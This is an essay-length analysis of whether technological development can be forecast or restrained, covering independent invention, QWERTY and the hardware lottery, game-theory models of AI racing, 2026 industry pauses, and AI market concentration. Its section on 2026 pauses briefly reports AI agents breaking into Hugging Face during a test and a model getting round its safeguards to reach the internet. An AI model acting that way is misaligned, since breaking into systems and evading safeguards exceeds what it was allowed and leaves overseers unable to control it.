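Lichkovski argues that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Lichkovski believes that civilisation would probably have ended if Petrov had followed the rules and reported an attack. That may be too strong, since his superiors could also have doubted the report, but a nuclear war would have changed the course of technology.

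He argues that smaller differences matter too, because each one changes the conditions for later inventions and the effects accumulate. In the drift model's terms, he denies that the shocks are independent and leave the drift unchanged. He seems right about wars and collapses, but less so about the loss of a single inventor, since Gray was ready with nearly the same telephone if Bell had given up.

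Social context can also change what an invention does. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting enough type was difficult because Chinese writing uses thousands of characters. Alphabets needed far fewer pieces, and printing spread rapidly in Europe. Both societies invented movable type, as the fixed-order view would predict, but someone who knew only that it was coming could not have predicted how differently it would affect the two societies.

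Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, questions whether the past is a good guide. He agrees that humanity is not currently very coordinated, but he thinks its capacity to act deliberately is growing. A civilisation with enough of this capacity could choose which technologies to develop. The past pattern, which comes from societies that could not make such choices, would then no longer apply.

Heilbroner had reached a similar view through a different argument. He thought technological determinism was a problem specific to a period when markets and science had set off rapid technical change but people had only rudimentary means of guiding it. He expected the problem to last until the public gained much more control over technology than it had in 1967.

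Kulveit's argument is hard to test because the trend towards coordination is much harder to measure than the trend in computing power. He also describes a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless, and a capacity for choice would be of little use if it arrived second.

### Keyboards and the hardware lottery

Even when a technology is bound to appear, early accidents may decide its design. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners developed for a typewriter that went on sale in the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the market became locked into this layout. Typists learned the one that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. Economists call this path dependence: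 an outcome depends on early, often accidental, steps that later become hard to reverse.

In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited experiments by the US Navy in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, the world had kept an inferior keyboard for decades because of an accident.

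Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's comparison had serious flaws, and they found evidence that Dvorak had been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists needed more than 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further training than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. In later studies of hand movements, Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

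Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about speed. But they were asking whether the market had kept a bad product, while a forecaster wants to predict which layout will win. Efficiency can't determine that if several layouts work about equally well. Nobody in 1860 could have worked out QWERTY from the needs of typists, and French and German typists still use different versions of it.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker described a related effect in AI research in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her account, an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Chip makers later developed graphics processors to do many similar calculations at once for video games, and neural networks need the same kind of calculation.

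In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network with a billion connections, which learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team trained a network of that size at a much lower cost, on three machines with graphics processors. Chip makers have since designed hardware specifically for neural networks, which makes it harder for approaches that need a different kind of chip to compete.

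Demand for better video games may explain part of neural networks' lead over other approaches to AI. Without that demand, neural networks might have taken off later, and a different approach might have had more time to develop. But the calculations that graphics chips perform are also useful in many areas of science and engineering, so somebody might have built suitable chips anyway. We have only one history of computing, so we can't tell which is more likely.

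### Which forecasts survive

Forecasts of what kind of technology will appear are fairly reliable if its prerequisites exist and many people can see why they would want it. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, so someone would very likely have developed one even without Cyrus McCormick, the American who became famous for his. Forecasts of the order in which technologies will appear are reliable when one requires another, as electric lighting requires a supply of electricity. Otherwise, money and attention can change which comes first. Forecasts of the form a technology will take are the least reliable, unless physics or cost leaves only one design that works.

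This is a problem for Mechanize, because its main conclusion about AI is partly a forecast of form. Barnett and colleagues say that companies will inevitably build autonomous agents that replace workers, and that people can't choose to have only tools that assist workers. The independent invention of the telephone does little to support this. It suggests that some kind of advanced AI would have arrived even without any particular company, but not what that AI would do.

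There is a separate economic argument for automation. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. If the robots are cheap and reliable enough, many customers will prefer them. This argument depends on costs and on what people are willing to buy or permit, not on whether the same things have been invented more than once.

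Drago replies that workers will pay a lot for tools that keep them competitive, which could create a large market for AI that assists people. He thinks the order of development matters because the incentive to build such tools is greatest while ordinary people still have money to spend. If companies automate enough jobs first, too few people may be able to afford the tools.

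## Does competition defeat attempts to hold a technology back?

A society that can invent something may still decide not to use it. Barnett and colleagues think rivals take this choice away if the technology would make its adopters much richer or stronger.

### How rivalry selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a mechanism for this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). By then, many historians of technology had rejected the idea that technology drives history, because whenever they studied an invention closely, they found people with competing plans making choices. Dafoe thought they were right about the details but missed patterns that appear only over centuries. He illustrated this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, by imagining scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves. A colleague notices that the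 water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but they dismiss her because nobody can see the Moon pulling.

In Dafoe's account, military and economic rivalry pushes societies to adopt new technologies. If one society adopts a technology and becomes richer or better armed, its rivals must either adopt it too or gradually lose trade, territory and people to that society. Eventually most of the surviving societies use the technology, including some that would have preferred not to.

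Competition can push states to adopt a technology even when wars are rare, because rulers often see the threat coming and adopt the technology before anyone attacks. This pressure is hard to observe, since a historian may find officials in the records who sincerely believed in modernisation and no sign that a rival forced them into it.

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Japan had firearms, but the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, which is probably too strong, since many villagers kept guns to scare animals off their crops. But Japan's forces did fall far behind European armies. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and said he would return with more ships. Within 15 years the old government had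 fallen, and the new one sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island. On the steppes of Asia, a country without modern weapons would have had much less time. Dafoe also thinks that military competition has weakened a lot in the modern era, although politicians can still win support for a policy by warning that a rival is getting ahead. His mechanism therefore applies best over long periods, where competition is intense and the technology gives a clear advantage. It is little help in predicting small design choices, such as the shape of a bicycle.

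The mechanism also gives no dates. Someone who predicted in 1650 that Japan would have to rearm would have been right, but the rearmament came two centuries later. Rivalry does not necessarily select what is good for people either. Farming spread across most of the world even though, as Dafoe notes, evidence suggests it made the typical person less healthy for a long time.

### A game with two companies

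Whether competition defeats an attempt to hold a technology back depends on what each competitor would gain by going ahead with it. Suppose two companies can each either pause a dangerous technology or race to build it. The table shows what one company gets under each combination of choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 in one version, 2 in another | 1 |

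If racing alone gives a company 4, racing is always better, because the company gets 4 instead of 3 when the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 when the other races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing alone yields 2, a company should pause when its rival pauses and race when its rival races. "All pause" and "all race" are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is 50% or higher.

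The companies compete in both versions, and only one payoff has changed. Forecasting the outcome requires knowing what a company gains by racing alone. A six-month lead might bring lasting dominance, or everyone else might soon copy the product.

Restraint gets harder to sustain as that payoff rises. At 2.5, a company needs to be 67% sure that its rival will pause, and at 2.9 it needs to be 91% sure. Having more rivals also makes restraint harder. If the payoffs stay the same but a pause works only when everybody joins, a company with five independent rivals has to be about 87% sure that each one will pause to reach the 50% threshold.

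Repeated rounds can make a pause stable even if a company that races alone gets 4. Suppose each company pauses until the other races, and then races forever. A company that breaks the pause gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it expects to lose overall if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This works only if the companies can see each other racing and there is a later round, which there won't be if the race ends with one winner in permanent control.

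People in technology races seem to respond to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players based their choices on their opponent's previous behaviour, and that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This makes a pause proposed by the leader less likely to succeed, because the trailing company has the most reason to refuse. But players in an experiment risk far less than companies or governments do.

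### The race to the precipice

The companies in this game can only pause or race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what happens to caution once several teams are already racing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
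3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

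If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.

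Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give the following results.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
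| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, information about rivals can also raise the risk. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If its lead over the second team is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety so much.

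Adding teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. When capability matters much more than risk-taking, five teams are safer than two because the most capable of five is rarely weak. With μ at 10 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

No team in the model can leave the race or agree to stop, so we can't use it to judge whether a pause would hold. Its results do suggest changes a government could make, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research where cutting safety gains little time.

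*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each set their own pace by choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prize for all of them. When three companies race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all three, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

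These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then calculates how strongly they must want to win to make that worthwhile. His finding that the contest for the prize explains most of the haste therefore follows partly from his assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of desire to win fits the assumed pace.

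His result about a single company seems to depend less on the exact numbers. If one company slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a common rule.

Openness reduces the danger in Gan's model, whereas information increases it in the earlier one, but the two models describe different kinds of openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn how far ahead their rivals are, and so how careful they can be and still win. In Gan's model, companies publish the discoveries themselves, so nobody can get ahead. He acknowledges that real companies publish late, hold some research back, and help foreign rivals when they do publish.

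A more pessimistic argument applies even without a race between equals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI. If each had a 2% chance of going ahead when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one would do so would be 77%. However, most of those projects had no prospect of building the most advanced systems, and a small number of companies with enough chips are easier to monitor than 72 projects.

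### Five technologies that people tried to restrain

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test of whether people can restrain a technology, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to stop their spread. But there are only nine nuclear powers today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Germany and Japan could have built their own but relied on American protection. A forecaster who reasoned from rivalry in 1945 would have correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would follow the United States in building the bomb, but would probably have expected far more countries to build it than did.

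Biological weapons are a better example of restraint. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet cheating is some evidence that competition defeats restraint, but the United States did not restart its own programme, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage. Biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them, so a country that already had nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing biological ones.

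Human cloning seems to show that people can hold back a technology because they think it is wrong. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country would have to wait decades for any advantage from cloning, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible, so no country has yet lost anything by abstaining. Their reply is reasonable, but it also means that we can learn little from cloning about a technology that gives a country an advantage within a year.

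In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, restricted its export, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but the best-known case never reached prosecution. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, and never charged him. Encryption was very hard to restrain because anyone could copy the software for free. Training an advanced AI, by contrast, takes large data centres and scarce chips, which a government can find and count. Once the AI has been trained, however, a thief can copy it much as people copied PGP.

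Nuclear power in the United States is the case where the two sides agree most about the facts. Regulation and rising costs held it back, although reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Barnett and colleagues don't count this as successful control of an important technology, because Americans could burn coal and gas instead.

In all five cases, the technology spread more when it gave its users a larger advantage. That fits Dafoe's mechanism, but the evidence is weak because there are only five cases and people chose them to suit an argument. As Drago objected, people can also easily decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was not worth much.

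### Can people build a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues' explanation of nuclear power implies that people can restrain a technology if something else works about as well for nearly the same price. The two-company game shows why this might be true. A good substitute reduces what a company gains by racing alone and what it loses by pausing alone. If the payoff is 2.5 for racing alone and 1.5 for pausing alone, with the other payoffs unchanged, a company is better off pausing whatever its rival does.

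Drago accepts that substitutes matter but thinks people can create them, as they did with wind and solar power. He thinks the harm from a technology creates a market for a less harmful alternative, and that this market is bigger when the harm is worse.

Renewable energy shows that substitutes can emerge for a technology that once had none. But this took decades, and countries kept burning fossil fuels in the meantime. Renewables made it cheaper to give up coal that was already in use, so they are not an example of holding a technology back until a substitute arrives. Drago recognises that AI may not allow as much time as climate change did.

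Dafoe doubts that people can steer technology this way very often. Someone has to find two paths that could both work, which is so hard that a person who could do it reliably would have an excellent business. They then have to predict the effects of each path, including the technologies it would lead to. He thinks it is more feasible to develop a safety measure early, and gives the example of seat belts, which people could have invented before cars. Seat belts make cars safer, but they don't give anyone a reason to do without cars.

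### Pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company made its restraint depend on its competitive position, as the competition argument predicts.

Over the summer, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, both slowed down. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the slowdown to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no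 formal agreement to do so.

In September, after a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

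Meanwhile, executives and staff were asking for a slower race. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should pace its most advanced work. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once and that Elon Musk expressed support. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

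President Trump was sceptical, and said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, such an accord can make each step safer but will not slow the race. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

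The companies resumed some of their work during the autumn. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) links to a 6 November report that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated "critical" for cybersecurity. But on 30 November Anthropic disclosed another delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

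Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic used the time to improve its security and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

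The companies would call for a slowdown even in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so their calls don't show that they are in the version of the game where a pause can hold. The pauses themselves are better evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma should never pause alone, at least if the game is played once.

Still, a pause may benefit the company that pauses in ways the game leaves out. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing failures that it had to fix anyway, and a company that trains a valuable model with poor security may have it stolen. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down could also help the companies' finances, because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it disclosed the delay, but on the same day a broker recommended them and the company joined an MSCI stock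 index.

The size of the steps fits the competition argument better. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors' capabilities. For the whole industry, Amodei proposed an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. So he was willing to accept a much longer delay if his rivals had to accept it too. He said only a law could ensure everyone complied. OpenAI asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, but it did not say what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

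The companies may not be able to arrange this between themselves. UA.News notes that competition law could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether it would be legal. A law would solve that problem and could also change the payoffs. If racing alone has a payoff of 4 and a government imposes a fine of 2 on every company that races, the payoff falls to 2 for racing alone and to −1 for racing together, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. This works only if the law covers all the serious rivals, and an American law would not cover Chinese companies.

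A slowdown would also face opposition at home. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs one, and his company would sell fewer chips if it happened. Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its smaller competitors.

None of the 2026 pauses tested whether people can give up a technology, because the companies always intended to continue. The pauses mostly affect the timeline, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay past January if its security is still not good enough. A year's delay while rivals kept training would be much stronger evidence against the competition argument than a delay of six weeks.

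## Does transformative technology concentrate market power?

A pause is harder to sustain when a company has many rivals. But people who forecast from structure often expect the number of rivals to shrink, because they think a few firms eventually control powerful technologies.

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Those firms have market power if they can keep prices well above costs, or lower quality, without losing many customers. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, argues that we can foresee how dominant firms will behave even when we can't foresee what a technology will do. His main example is Amazon, where he and his colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive than the best ordinary search results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon said the research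 misrepresented limited data. O'Reilly's argument applies only once a firm has become dominant.

### What pushes a market towards a few firms

High fixed costs favour large firms when each extra user costs little to serve. Suppose a product costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each user. In the first year, a firm with 100 million users spends $20 per user, while a rival with 10 million users spends $110.

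Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find this cost structure in AI. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. A year later, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, a price probably close to the cost of producing them. Customers can use the same model to plan holidays or check computer code, so a company can spread its training costs over many kinds of customer.

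Spending on computing power for the most advanced models has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, which could reduce the number of companies the market can support. Suppose AI companies have a combined surplus of $30 billion a year after the cost of serving their customers, and each must spend $3 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market has room for ten companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the combined surplus only doubles, there is room for four after two years and for one after five. If the surplus triples too, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the cost or the surplus will grow faster.

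A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as other people adopt it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. Network effects are much weaker for AI models, because a chatbot does not get much better for one user when another signs up.

A firm's users also provide data, which can improve its product and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters for AI but isn't the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can favour a firm that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

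They are more worried about a different feedback loop, in which the company with the best AI model may develop the next one fastest because the model helps its programmers write code. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the company's lead could keep growing.

Control of scarce inputs can keep out new firms even when customers would welcome them. In AI these inputs are mainly chips, skilled researchers and data. Researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, so a company with plenty of chips can hire more easily. Data is also getting harder to collect. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's software from gathering their articles.

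### What pushes the other way

Rivals can copy a successful product, often for much less than it cost to invent. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by November 2024, 16 AI developers had models that ranked above the original version on a popular leaderboard. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Falling costs help imitators. According to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, effective compute (training computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) grows tenfold a year. If spending grows by a factor of 3.1 a year, each dollar buys about 3.2 times as much effective compute as the year before. A model that cost $130 million to train in 2023 would then cost about $12 million in 2025. This rough calculation combines two separate estimates, but it shows that leading can get more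 expensive while catching up to last year's leader gets cheaper.

Some companies let anyone download and run their models, as Meta did with Llama. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it gave up little revenue by offering Llama for free. As a latecomer, it also had few other ways to attract attention.

Governments can also block mergers, break up companies or make them share data. But in March 2024, Microsoft gained most of the benefits of buying Inflection, a smaller AI company, by hiring its co-founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020 and did not win until 2024. In 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

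Some safety measures would increase market concentration. For example, Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging AI teams, which would leave fewer competitors. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns against measures that reduce competition among AI providers, because a small group of people could end up with too much power.

### Arthur's model

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered markets in which competing firms gain an advantage as they grow. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Marshall thought such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be.

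The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this problem in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of his article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time and never switch. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

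Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to prefer technology A or B. Each buyer chooses the one they prefer unless the other leads by ten or more adopters. At first, the gap between A and B goes up and down at random. Once either technology leads by ten, every later buyer chooses it. This takes 100 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

If A's supporters instead keep choosing A until B leads by 20, A wins two times in three. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can therefore calculate the odds and be sure there will be a monopoly, but can't say which technology will win. The winner may not be the better technology in the long run. Arthur suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars after a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s. That example is speculative, and another of his examples, the QWERTY keyboard, has held up poorly as a case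 of an inferior design winning.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Arthur also worked with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on a version that uses an urn. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that two other groups had independently described the same model by 1980, which makes it an example of multiple discovery.

The urn contains one ball for each customer, coloured according to the firm that customer chose. Every new customer adds a ball. If two equally attractive firms compete and one has a share *s* of the existing customers, its chance of winning the next is

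*s*^β ÷ (*s*^β + (1 − *s*)^β)

The exponent β measures how strongly success attracts more success. If β is 1, a firm's chance of winning the next customer equals its current share. *History Matters* explains that when both firms start with one customer each, every final split is equally likely. But the shares do settle down. A firm with 60 of the first 100 customers has about a 95% chance of ending up with 50% to 70% of the market.

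If β is 2, a firm with a 60% share wins the next customer with probability 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Because this probability is higher than its current share, its share tends to rise. The probability is 84% at a share of 69% and nearly 99% at a share of 90%, so one firm ends up with nearly the whole market.

| Exponent β | Chance that a firm with 60% wins the next customer | Long-run result |
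|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | A stable split that nobody can predict at the start |
| 1.1 | 61% | One firm takes nearly everything, but slowly |
| 2 | 69% | One firm takes nearly everything |

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the general result that, with any exponent β above 1, all but one of the firms eventually stop winning customers. The early customers largely determine which firm survives. If β is 2, a formula reviewed in the paper gives a firm with 52 of the first 100 customers about a 76% chance of becoming the monopolist, and a firm with 520 of the first 1,000 about a 99% chance. A forecaster therefore cannot name the monopolist when the market is young, but can often do so long before the monopoly is complete.

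The forecast depends on an exponent that is very hard to measure. Exponents of 1 and 1.1 lead to opposite long-run results, but a firm with a 60% share has a chance of winning the next customer that differs by only one percentage point between them. Telling them apart would take around 10,000 new customers, and the firm's share would have to stay close to 60% the whole time. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that such feedback can barely be measured in real systems.

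A dominant firm doesn't prove that the exponent β is above 1. If β is 0.9 and one firm's product is 20% more attractive than its rival's, that firm eventually gets about 86% of the market, whichever firm started ahead.

The urn is also an incomplete model of the AI market because its customers never leave and no new firms enter. A business can switch to another AI model within days if it has designed its software to allow this. Arthur also recognised that feedback can weaken. If a technology stops improving as more people adopt it, two rivals can both survive.

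### AI models

Korinek and Vipra have softened their forecast for AI models. When they first wrote about the market in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI had most of the business. An early version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), said the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". By November 2024, when 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, they wrote only that economies of scale "may create" such a tendency. Training costs had kept rising, as they expected, but the market had not become more concentrated.

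The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* adds that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

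Frequent changes in the leading model can overstate competition, because the count includes cases where a company replaces its own model. They are also compatible with a small, stable group of firms. Suppose three companies improve at the same speed and each releases a new model every six months, with their releases two months apart. The lead would change about 14 times in 28 months, always among the same three companies.

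The gaps between companies' scores are a better sign of competition. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026, ProPakistani reported that it scored 161, one point above OpenAI's best model. The top score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so this lead was equal to less than a month of progress. It was also Anthropic's first lead in more than a year, which shows that a company can remain competitive without having the top score.

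Open models are not far behind either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that continues, a company with the best model can charge a high price only to customers who are unwilling to wait a few months.

The pattern in market shares is different, because many customers stay with a familiar product. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30% and Google had 7%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. American officials consider a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The squares of the three largest shares alone add up to 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and if we count the two companies as one, the figure is 4,810. These shares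 are too old to describe today's market.

AI prices have fallen quickly. Less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought AI companies were barely covering their running costs. Economists expect this when rival products are close substitutes.

Low prices don't rule out a later monopoly. Digital platforms often competed at a loss for years until most of them ran out of money, and the survivors could then raise prices. The same could happen with AI companies if they can't recover their training costs.

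### Chips, cloud and capital

The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the market for AI models. An estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. That figure excludes other AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself, so it overstates Nvidia's share of all AI computing.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $115 billion two years later. Growing demand could explain that rise without market power. But Nvidia also kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, which a firm with close competitors could not normally do.

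Programmers have also written a great deal of software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes switching expensive. This is a network effect that AI models mostly lack. But Nvidia's largest customers are rich enough to replace it. Google already trains models on its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own. Governments are also paying for alternatives, and the latest Chinese state chip fund that Korinek and Vipra mention was worth $47.5 billion.

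But most of these alternatives don't reduce concentration in manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs, and it also makes chips for Google and Amazon. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. TSMC might lose little business even if every Nvidia customer switched to a chip of its own design.

Three companies dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. In mid-2025 Amazon had about 30% of the world market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. All three have invested in AI developers or built their own models, which gives them a way to favour some developers over others. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft could stifle OpenAI, because it was OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI has since made deals with other providers, so this is now less of a concern.

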